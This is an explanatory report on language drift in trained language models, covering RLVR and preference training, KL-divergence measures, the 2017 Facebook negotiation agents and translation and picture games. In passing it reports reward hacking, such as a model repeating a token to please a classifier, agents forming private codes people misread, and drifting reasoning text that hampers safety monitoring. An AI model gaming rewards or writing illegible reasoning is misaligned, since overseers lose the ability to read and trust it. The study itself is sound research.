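# Language drift in trained language models: how skewed data, reward training and model-written text change the way models write

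## What is language drift, and what does a model drift away from?

Language drift happens when training moves a language model's writing away from some reference, usually ordinary human text or the model's own earlier output. Sullivan and Koller (2026) give both mild and extreme examples in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. A mild example is "Claudish", the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's Claude models. A tool that translates Claudish into plain English changes "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" to "Only owners can merge." In an extreme example, evaluators at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found reasoning text from OpenAI's GPT-5 that contained the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed shortly by "Now final code steps".

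Mild drift annoys users, and severe drift also worries safety researchers, who read a model's reasoning text to predict what the model will do next. Both can arise from training on narrow or skewed text, training for reward, or training on text that other models wrote.

### How training shapes a model's language

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, written $p(w_{i+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_i)$. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so a model is also a probability distribution over texts. When a model drifts, some phrasings become more likely and others less likely.

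A model first learns its probabilities in pretraining. It reads a very large text collection and, at each position, incurs a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0.69. Training lowers the average loss, called the cross-entropy, over trillions of tokens. This moves the model towards the patterns in the collection, including any imbalance, and produces a base model.

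Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. The model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models, and every token of an example influences the model's wording.

In preference training, a model learns from judgments of answers instead of imitating examples. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. The model in training, now called the policy, writes its own answers (rollouts), and reinforcement learning makes the ones that the reward model scores highly more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Either way, training favors whatever wording the raters prefer or the reward model scores highly.

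In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result. In the simplest version, a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model writes its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Two chains of thought that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, however they are written.

Developers repeat and interleave these stages. The Chinese company DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to a base model and got DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained the successor in four stages: SFT on thousands of conversational reasoning examples, reinforcement learning, more SFT, and a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adds that the second SFT stage used about 600,000 reasoning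 examples that the partly trained model had generated, and that the last stage combined rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic with learned reward models for everything else. A single model can therefore have been trained to imitate people, to imitate a model and to earn two kinds of reward, and its finished prose does not show which of these produced a given habit.

### Drift from what?

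Researchers disagree about what the term "language drift" covers. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) uses it for dialogue agents that slowly lose the syntactic and semantic properties of language while they train to complete a task. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) treats "language drift", "reward hacking" and "alignment tax" as names for one phenomenon, in which a model improves on its reward and gets worse elsewhere. Sullivan and Koller exclude cases such as a model that repeats one token to score well on a sentiment classifier, and study only new linguistic behaviour that is coherent on its own terms. A broad definition, any training-caused movement away from a stated reference, covers all of these cases, but it can be applied only once the reference is specified.

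Drift is usually measured against human language, the base model, or the previous version of the same product. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) shows how much the results can differ depending on which baseline is used. Freeburg asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, then counted the em dashes in those essays and in eight published human essays. The human essays averaged 3.23 dashes per 1,000 words, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 10.62 and the later GPT-5.4 produced 1.43.

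GPT-5.4 uses about 87% fewer dashes than its predecessor and less than half the human average, though both models are within the human range. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare GPT-5.4 with its base model, because the company has not released the weights.

The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is public, produced 0.49 dashes per 1,000 words, and the tuned version produced none. That is a tiny shift from the base model, which used only four dashes in 8,186 words, and all four could have come from one essay. The tuned model's rate is lower than that of all eight human essays, but most of its distance from the human average was there before tuning. The human sample is small and leans towards criticism, journalism and technical writing, so its average is a loose benchmark for a school-style essay on an everyday topic.

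Each reference has a weakness. Human language varies widely and changes over time. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of research by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues on more than 880,000 texts, reports that language models are making writing styles more alike. Edited news prose may be an exception so far. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) found almost no change in the grammatical variety of *New York Times* opening paragraphs between 2023 and 2025.

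A base model stays fixed, but its writing can be unlike a person's. The older base models in the same comparison used a wider spread of lexical types (word classes defined by their grammatical behaviour) than the newspaper did, so a model could lose variety relative to its base and come closer to human writing. The previous version of a model may already have drifted, and small changes can add up over several releases without any one release looking unusual. It is still the most convenient reference for a developer who wants to catch a new habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case, in which use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

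### KL divergence

The standard number for how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same words it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

To compute the KL divergence, we draw words from $P$, divide each word's probability under $P$ by its probability under $Q$, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise.

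Take a vocabulary of two words, "complex" and "intricate". Suppose people choose "complex" 90% of the time and "intricate" 10%, while a tuned model splits them evenly. Starting from the human distribution,

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

Starting from the model,

$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511$$

The two directions give different values, sometimes very different ones. If the model never writes "intricate" and always writes "complex", the sum starting from the human distribution contains $0.1 \ln(0.1/0)$, which is infinite, while the sum starting from the model is only $\ln(1/0.9) = 0.105$. In practice models give every token some probability, so the infinite value becomes a large finite one. A divergence that starts from human text increases sharply when the model loses wording that people use, while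 one that starts from the model increases when the model produces wording that people rarely would.

Both directions are in use. Sullivan and Koller start from human language when they define drift for their proofs about RLVR. Preference training usually starts from the policy. As Noukhovitch and colleagues set out, the standard safeguard subtracts a penalty from the reward $r$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

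$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the model at the start of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty, averaged over the policy's own answers, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the policy to the initial model. In the two-word example, a policy that stops using a word its initial version used one time in ten incurs a penalty of only $0.105\beta$. Such a penalty does much more to stop a model from writing strange things than to stop it from losing expressions it rarely used.

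### The forms drift takes

A change in **word frequency** is the easiest form of drift to notice. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave six models about the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the results with what the human author wrote next. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and 23% of its outputs contained "tapestry". The base versions of Llama 3 showed no comparable pattern of overuse. The smaller one overused "Deborah", but largely because one output repeated the name 308 times.

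**Register and dialect** concern whether the language fits the occasion and the community. "Tapestry" is unremarkable in a novel and odd in a news report, and Reinhart and colleagues found that tuned models keep to a dense, noun-heavy style even when continuing informal speech. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports tests of seven tuned models in five registers. None reproduced the human spread of linguistic features, even with up to three human samples in the prompt. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the best overall match to human style came from a base model, Llama 3.1. OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 also did well, but cleaner data may have helped as well as the absence of tuning, because it predates the practice of training on synthetic text from earlier models. A dialect shift would be a model that moves from mixing British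 and American spelling to using only American spelling.

**Sentence structure** can change even when the words stay ordinary. In an experiment by Reinhart and colleagues, GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility", "evading Show's heavy blows") at 5.3 times the human rate. Gude and colleagues had models write news openings from a headline and three words. About a third of the newspaper's own sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 35 to 39% for older base models and 1 to 4% for newer tuned models. The prompts may explain some of the gap between the models, since the tuned models were explicitly asked to write a paragraph of several sentences, while the base models simply continued the text.

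Drift in **word meaning** is harder to spot because the sentences can look normal. Sullivan and Koller trained a small Llama model with RLVR on school mathematics problems. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30% discount. The trained model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", took off the discount, and then gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. The answer is right, but "the cost of the dog" has come to mean the groomer's bill. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), rewarding fluency, measured by the probability a language model assigned to the text, reduced drift somewhat but did not preserve meaning.

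**Switching between languages** within its reasoning was one of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's faults. DeepSeek attributed this to the base model's training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. Whether this counts as drift is debatable. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation, so mixed text may be closer to human language than it looks to a reader who knows only one of the languages.

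### What is not drift

A model can write in a skewed way because the human text it learned from was skewed. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched six pretraining collections for 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms, such as *-ize* and *-ise* spellings. The American share of the matches ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. A base model that uses American spelling 75% of the time has copied such a collection faithfully. A British user may reasonably object, but the model has not drifted from its data. If later training then raises the share to 90%, the extra 15 points are drift, and the original imbalance is inherited skew. Rebalancing the pretraining text would address the inherited skew, but correcting the drift would mean changing the later training.

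Drift can also come from skewed data, because later training uses data of its own. Nayeem and Rafiei also examined 21 public datasets for SFT, preference training and safety training. American forms were the most common in every dataset and made up 76% of all matches. A base model that moves towards such a dataset does drift, even if people wrote every line of it. Separating the effects of pretraining and later training requires comparing a base model with its tuned version on the same task, as Reinhart and colleagues did for Llama 3. The base models' vocabulary stayed close to human usage, so the researchers concluded that tuning had introduced the word bias. They could not tell which part of tuning was responsible because the developers do not publish the details.

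Training is meant to move a model away from its base model to some extent, since a chatbot should not write like a random web page. After solving a problem, the base models in Sullivan and Koller's experiments kept inventing and answering new questions until they hit the length limit. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of what a small Qwen model gained from RLVR came from learning to stop. Learning to stop adds to the KL divergence from the base model, just as picking up a verbal tic would, so KL divergence alone can't be used to distinguish improvement from damage.

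Intended and unintended changes can also occur together. When OpenAI trained ChatGPT to have an optional "Nerdy" personality, it unintentionally rewarded metaphors about goblins. GPT-4o's news paragraphs contained very few quotations, which Gude and colleagues suspect is a result of training against invented facts. The model was given only a headline and three words, so it would have had to invent any quotation from an official. Avoiding quotations was arguably good behaviour in that test, but it also made the prose less like a newspaper's.

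Finally, repeated rewriting can change a text even when the model stays the same. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence, fed the result back in, and repeated this 50 times with the weights fixed. When the models always picked the most likely token, the sentences soon began repeating in short loops. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Sampling tokens at random produced new versions for longer. The wording changes from round to round, but the model's probabilities for any given input stay the same unless someone trains it on the rewritten sentences.

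## How was language drift first observed?

Language drift first drew wide attention in 2017, when researchers at Facebook trained two programs to bargain with each other in English. Over the next six years, researchers studied drift in small games involving bargaining, translation and pictures. The games were simple enough to show which parts of a language change when training rewards only the outcome of a conversation.

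### The negotiating agents

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 written negotiations between pairs of people. Each pair had to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). The items were worth different amounts to each person, and neither could see the other's values. A person who got every item earned 10 points, and both people earned nothing if they failed to agree.

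The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate these dialogues. It wrote fluent English but accepted poor offers too easily, so they had it practise against another copy of itself with reinforcement learning. After each dialogue, training made the network's words more likely if it had scored above its running average and less likely if it had scored below. The score depended only on the deal, so the network earned no reward for keeping to English.

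When the researchers updated both copies, the agents' English became incoherent. Lewis's slides from a talk on the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, show one agent writing "balls have zero to me to me to me", with "to me" repeated many more times. The other replied with fragments such as "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops.

The researchers stopped updating one of the agents, so the learner always faced a partner trained only on human dialogues. They also added one update of ordinary imitation on the human data after every four reinforcement learning updates.

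With both changes, the agent stayed close to human English. Its perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.) Some of that rise may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English.

Agents that combined reinforcement learning with planning ahead wrote good English, but they often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, so these words no longer meant that they had accepted. Their human partners found this frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from the human data that people rarely kept bargaining after a message that began this way.

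Practice against a simulated partner also transferred poorly to people. The agent trained with reinforcement learning averaged 7.1 points against the imitation model, which scored 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.3, slightly less than the imitation model's 4.7, and more of its negotiations ended without a deal.

### The "secret language" story

The paper caused little alarm when it came out in June 2017. At the end of July, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the headlines, including one in which the *Sun* asked whether machines were taking over.

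Facebook's June announcement, *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate*, had supplied part of the story by saying that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating" when both were updated. The researchers changed the training but did not stop the project in alarm. Mike Lewis gave the reason for the change in a remark that The Independent reprinted: "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". The Register described the change as fixing a software bug, but this is also slightly wrong because the program was doing what its reward favoured.

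It was not surprising that the agents abandoned English. In Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal*, one of the researchers said the bots started with human language only because they had been trained to imitate people, and had no particular reason to keep it. Other groups had already seen agents develop codes from scratch, whereas Facebook's agents began with English and lost it. Gizmodo quoted the team's Dhruv Batra using the word "drift," which caught on: "Agents will drift off understandable language and invent codewords for themselves."

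### The translation game

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because there are many reasonable things to say at each turn. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* used translation instead, where every message has a known correct meaning.

The game uses two translation models. One turns a French sentence into English, and the other turns that English into German. Both first learned from translated TED talks. They then trained together on photo captions, for which the researchers supplied only the French and German versions. The English–German model learned to predict the correct German caption from whatever message it received. The French–English model earned a reward equal to the log-probability that its partner then gave to the correct German:

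$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{message})$$

This reward doesn't require the message to be in English. The researchers held back the English captions and used them to check how the message had changed. They scored both languages with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

They also tried two additions to the reward. The first measured fluency as the log-probability of the message under a separate English language model. The second was an image-matching model's score for how well the message fitted the photograph that the caption described.

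| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| French–English model frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Translation reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Plus fluency, judged by a model of Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Plus fluency and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Plus fluency, judged by a model of photo captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Plus fluency and images | 26.24 | 27.86 |

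With the translation reward alone, the German score rose by about 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The German model still produced a sentence about an older man in black.

Most of the improvement in German did not depend on drift. The German score still rose by 6 points when the French–English model was frozen so that its English could not change. The runs that constrained the English to limit drift also produced better German than the run that let it drift. The researchers suggest that the constraints helped by giving the two models a more stable language to work with.

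The fluency reward recovered much of the lost English, mainly its grammar. In a test on TED talks, the researchers checked how often the model used words from the reference translation. The reward raised the figure for "to" from 22% to 55%. The figure for nouns barely changed, from 38% to 39%, and the figure for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. The old man's caption became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which reads much better but no longer gives the jacket's colour. Adding images brought adjectives back to 33%, and the caption mentioned the black jacket again.

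Words could also take on new meanings. One model trained on the translation reward alone wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the English reference had "child". Its partner translated "punk" as *Kind*, the German for child, so the mistake did not lower the reward. The researchers saw a few such swaps with the fluency reward and none once they added images.

How much the images helped is less certain. With the language model trained on captions, adding images raised the English score by only about 1 point, and the runs without images varied by more than that. The language model's training text mattered at least as much, since switching from Wikipedia to captions added more than 3 points.

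### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) sorted these failures into three kinds in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. Semantic drift is a mismatch between a message and what it describes. Pragmatic drift is a difference between how a person and the agent's partner interpret a message.

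They studied all three with a picture game. A speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener has to pick the scene described. The speaker began as an ordinary captioning model, and people who read its captions picked the right scene 78% of the time. The researchers then rewarded the speaker whenever a listener model, trained alongside it, chose correctly.

The reward made the captions worse for people. The listener model chose correctly 82% of the time, but people only 62%. One caption read "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated over and over. A KL penalty for moving away from the original captioner kept the sentences mostly intact, but people still did worse than before the reward training, at 69%.

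Leaving the captioner unchanged worked better. The frozen captioner wrote 20 candidate captions, and a separate component learned which one to send. With the best variant, people picked the right picture 86% of the time. The component could still choose a wrong caption, and one variant sent "the tent is in the tree" for a picture of a tent on the ground.

The researchers isolated pragmatic drift by having the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When they trained only the component that chose the caption, people did slightly better than the listener model (92% against 88%). When they also trained both agents' image-processing parts, the listener model rose to 96% and people fell to 88%.

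In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, but the listener model still chose correctly. The researchers think the pair had attached extra meaning to the phrase, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. The drop for people was small, but a test that compared each caption only with its own picture would have missed the problem.

### Seeded iterated learning

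Lu and colleagues looked for a remedy that needed neither images nor a separate language model. They borrowed from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner who hears only a limited number of examples tends to pick up the regular patterns and miss the oddities. Seeded iterated learning uses this to filter out drift:

1. Copy the current model, called the student, to make a teacher.
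2. Train the teacher on the task for a while. In the translation game this took 4,000 steps, during which its English could start to drift.
3. Have the teacher translate a set of French sentences, and train the student to imitate the results for only 200 steps.
4. Train the student's German-writing partner for 300 steps on the student's new messages, then start again.

The filter seemed to work as intended. In most rounds, a language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the English of the teacher the student had just imitated. Ordinary training on the task cut the English score from 29.4 to 14.5, while seeded iterated learning kept it at 29.4 and reached a slightly higher German score.

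Mixing the original English training data back into the task training was simpler and did almost as well, with an English score of 29.7 and a German score only 1 point lower. When 22 people compared translations, they clearly disliked the output of ordinary task training, but they showed no reliable preference between seeded iterated learning and either the mixing method or the original model. Rare words still caused errors. For a sentence about a man climbing a rock wall, seeded iterated learning produced "a man that the datawall of the datad."

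The method worked only while it was in use. When the researchers switched it off partway through and continued with ordinary training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept improving.

### Training on several tasks

A word's meaning may also be more stable if several tasks depend on it. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) first showed this in a minimal game. An instructor sees a shape and sends either "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the message naming the correct button, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor follows the message.

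If $\theta_I + \theta_E$ starts below 1, training on the reward reverses the meanings. For example, if the executor follows messages 60% of the time but the instructor is right only 30% of the time, the pair can earn more reward by having the executor do the opposite of what it is told, and training leads to that result. With a second instructor that has the same starting habits but whose task pairs the shapes with the opposite buttons, the two instructors' effects on the shared executor cancel out at first, so its initial tendency to follow messages prevails. The proof covers only these very simple agents.

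The researchers then tested the idea in a strategy game, where an instructor model gave orders in English and an executor model carried them out. When trained on a single set of rules, the executor often trained spearmen when told to train swordsmen, probably because spearmen were slightly stronger. Training on three versions of the rules reduced such mismatches by about a third. It also helped the executor work with an instructor that imitated human players and that it had not trained with, raising the pair's win rate from 48% to 61%.

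### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed a cheaper remedy in 2023. Their method, Elastic Reset, keeps a running average of the model's weights during training. If $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\bar\theta$ for the average, each step updates the average by

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta\,\bar\theta$$

where $\eta$ is a number just below 1. At regular intervals the method replaces the current model with the average, and then sets the average back to the original model. Training continues from there. In the translation game the researchers did this twice in 50,000 steps. The first reset cost a little German and recovered a lot of English, and the German caught up within 5,000 steps.

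They compared it with earlier remedies in the same game, but used larger Transformer models instead of the older recurrent networks. Scores from the two papers can therefore be compared only within a column.

| Method | Lu and colleagues: English / German | Noukhovitch and colleagues: English / German |
|---|---|---|
| French–English model frozen | 29.4 / 22.0 | 36.3 / 30.8 |
| Task training only | 14.5 / 27.1 | 29.6 / 33.2 |
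| Original training data mixed in | 29.7 / 27.4 | 35.2 / 32.2 |
| KL penalty | – | 30.8 / 33.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 / 28.3 | 27.3 / 28.2 |
| Elastic Reset | – | 36.3 / 32.9 |

Elastic Reset fully preserved the English and kept nearly all of the gain in German. Seeded iterated learning did worse than plain task training, even after extensive tuning and correspondence with its inventors. Its success in 2020 may have depended on details of the original set-up. Mixing in the original data worked well both times.

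Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried their method, Elastic Reset, on LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained to answer technical questions using a reward model. Standard training with a KL penalty cut the share of programming problems that LLaMA-7B solved on the first try from 11.0% to 7.8%. With Elastic Reset, the share stayed at 11.0% and the reward was at least as high. However, the researchers chose when to reset by judgement, and they measured success with reward models rather than by asking people.

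### What carries over to larger models

Language drifts under RLVR for the same reason it did in the translation game. The reward usually doesn't depend on the wording that leads to a correct answer, much as the game's reward didn't depend on the English. Sullivan and Koller's model called a groomer's bill "the cost of the dog", which is the same kind of error as writing "punk" for "child" in the translation game. A check on fluency alone could miss both errors.

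Private codes between two agents are less of a concern in ordinary training today. In the picture game, the listener could learn to read extra meaning into "Mike has a hat" because it was being trained too. By contrast, a program that checks answers never changes, and a reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains against it. The risk returns if developers update the reward model during training or train several models together, and Noukhovitch and colleagues note that drift gets worse in such set-ups.

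The early collapses into "table table table" are also a poor guide to what a large model will do, because the translation models were tiny and had learned their English from TED talks. When LLaMA-7B was trained for reward with the standard method, its perplexity on human-written answers rose only from 4.43 to 4.62. But that perplexity measures how well the model predicts human text, and the model's own writing could have changed more.

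Some of the remedies are hard to apply to other tasks and models. Images can help ground a caption but offer little help with a legal argument or a proof. Lazaridou and colleagues expected their method of choosing among a frozen model's sentences to work poorly with general-purpose models, whose samples may not suit the task. Mixing in the original training data is still possible, but it becomes expensive when that data runs to trillions of tokens.

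Researchers could measure drift in the translation game by comparing the model's message with the English version that came with every French caption. Drift is much harder to measure in larger models because a chatbot's reply or a chain of thought has no single correct wording.

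## How can drift be measured?

Researchers have no correct answer to check a large model's writing against, so they measure drift by comparing many texts at once or by comparing the probabilities that two models give to the same text. Comparing probabilities detects almost any change but doesn't show what kind. Counts of words and grammatical constructions are easier to interpret, but each count covers only what a researcher decided to look for.

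### KL divergence between models

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every text they could write, and there are infinitely many. In practice researchers draw $M$ texts from model $P$, compare each text's probability under $P$ with its probability under model $Q$, and average the logarithms of the ratios:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln \frac{P(y_m)}{Q(y_m)}$$

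This estimate is right on average, but it can be far off when the sample is small. In the earlier two-word example, the model chose "complex" and "intricate" equally often, while people chose "complex" 90% of the time. Each "complex" contributes $\ln(0.5/0.9) = -0.588$ and each "intricate" contributes 1.609, so the true average is 0.511. With three draws, there is a one in eight chance that all of them are "complex", which gives an estimate of −0.588 even though a KL divergence can't be negative.

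A common correction, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds $Q(y)/P(y) - 1$ to each term. The added amount averages zero and changes the two contributions to 0.212 and 0.809, which are both positive and closer together than before.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that the correction can also make the estimate noisier. The paper tested a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, the plain estimate of the divergence from the tuned model to the original averaged 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's version averaged 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review that the original was far more likely to write, which made the ratio $Q/P$ enormous.

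The researchers' estimator removes some of the randomness from sampling. At each position in a sampled text, it computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, then adds up the results. In the two-word example, it gives 0.511 whichever word comes up. On the film reviews, its standard deviation was 0.11, and the plain estimate would need about twice as many samples to match that.

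The source of the samples determines the direction of the KL divergence. Wording that the tuned model has lost hardly ever appears in its own text, so a researcher looking for lost wording has to use text from the original model or from people. According to the PyTorch documentation, Schulman's formula doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction when the tokens come from any source other than the tuned model.

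Human language poses a further problem because nobody can look up its probabilities. Sullivan and Koller treat the human distribution as an unknown fixed point and do not try to compute it. Part of the problem goes away when two models are compared on the same human text. The divergence from human language $P$ to a model $\pi$ is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi) = \text{cross-entropy}(P, \pi) - \text{entropy}(P)$$

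A model's average loss on human text is the entropy of that text plus the model's divergence from it. The entropy is unknown, but it does not depend on the model, so a rise in loss estimates the rise in divergence. When LLaMA-7B's perplexity on human answers rose from 4.43 to 4.62, its estimated divergence grew by $\ln(4.62/4.43)$, or about 0.04 per token.

Measuring a model's loss on human text is a weak way to detect verbal tics. Suppose training gives "goblin" an extra 1% of the probability at every position and scales everything else down to fit. The model will then write "goblin" about once every hundred tokens, which readers would notice, but its loss on human text will rise by only $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 per token.

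*Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026) takes openings from natural text and computes the divergence from the original model's next-token distribution to the tuned model's. Because the tuned model has new tokens for catalogue items, the calculation leaves those out and rescales the remaining probabilities. This is a useful compromise for developers because it catches changes in how a model continues ordinary prose, though it doesn't show how the model behaves after writing a strange sentence of its own.

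All of these methods need token probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for a closed commercial model. Comparing two models token by token also requires a shared vocabulary. KL divergence adds up over a text, so a model that starts writing longer answers will tend to have a larger total even if its wording is no stranger. Reporting the divergence per token as well helps to separate changes in length from changes in wording.

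### Word frequencies

One simple way to measure drift is to compare how often words appear in two collections of text. If a word appears in a fraction $f$ of the texts under study and the fraction expected from the reference is $e$, the frequency gap is $f - e$ and the frequency ratio is $f/e$. The gap highlights common words, while the ratio highlights rare ones. A rise from 50% to 60% of texts gives a gap of 10 percentage points but a ratio of only 1.2, whereas a rise from 0.1% to 1% gives a gap of only 0.9 percentage points but a ratio of 10.

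*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applied both measures to 15.1 million abstracts. It predicted each word's 2024 frequency by extending its 2021–2022 trend, treating any falling trend as flat. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted.

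In 2024, 454 words passed the threshold for excess use, compared with 190 in 2021, when COVID-19 vocabulary peaked. The pandemic words were mostly content words, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the 454 were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

The researchers used the gap to estimate how many abstracts had passed through a language model. They counted abstracts containing at least one word from a set of marker words, so an abstract with several counted only once. The gap was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rarer words and 13.4 for a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "within". The researchers concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

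That is a low estimate, because many model-assisted abstracts contain none of the marker words and some would have contained them anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, derived a tighter bound. Let $\beta$ be the share of papers written with a model's help, and let $h$ and $m$ be a word's frequency in unassisted and assisted papers. The observed frequency is then $f = (1-\beta)h + \beta m$, which gives

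$$\beta = \frac{f - h}{m - h} \geq \frac{f - h}{1 - h}$$

since $m$ can't exceed 1. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts against a predicted 33%, so at least $0.17/0.67$, or 25%, had a model's help. With larger sets of words, chosen so that nearly every assisted text would contain at least one, the estimate for full papers reached 89%.

These figures measure how far models' wording has spread through published papers, whose authors may have used any model or edited its text. To measure drift in a particular model, researchers have to count words in its own output. The spread still affects the choice of a reference text for comparison, because recent "human" writing may contain model text and people may have started copying or avoiding words such as "delve".

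The ratio of a word's frequency in model texts to its frequency in human texts is unreliable when the word is rare. If a word appears in none of 1,000 human texts and five of 1,000 model texts, the ratio is infinite. Kobak and colleagues avoid this by calculating each frequency as $(a+1)/(b+1)$, where $a$ is the number of texts containing the word and $b$ is the total number of texts. The ratio is then 6. A word that appeared in only one of the model texts would still get a ratio of 2, which is very weak evidence, so they also ignore words found in fewer than one abstract in 10,000. Counting texts instead of occurrences keeps a single repetitive text from distorting the result, since an output that repeated "Deborah" 308 times would count once.

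A large ratio doesn't prove that a model caused the change. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, began with about 7,300 words that had become significantly more common in abstracts. They discarded words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 whose rise was unexplained. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept only the 21 words that it also overused. "Mash" had become ten times as common for no obvious reason, but it was not known as a ChatGPT word.

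Word counts don't detect changes in meaning. They would show that the translation model had started writing "punk" unusually often, but not that it was using the word to mean "child".

### Grammatical and rhetorical profiles

A model can avoid every suspicious word and still build its sentences in an unusual way. In a comparison published in *PNAS* in 2025, Reinhart and colleagues measured 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber developed to tell registers apart. The features include word length, hedges such as "almost", passives that don't name who acted, and nominalisations (nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness").

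GPT-4o used nominalisations at 2.1 times the human rate and agentless passives at about half the human rate. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to human rates than the tuned versions. Model size made little difference. The models and the human authors continued the same texts, so differences in topic can't explain much of the gap.

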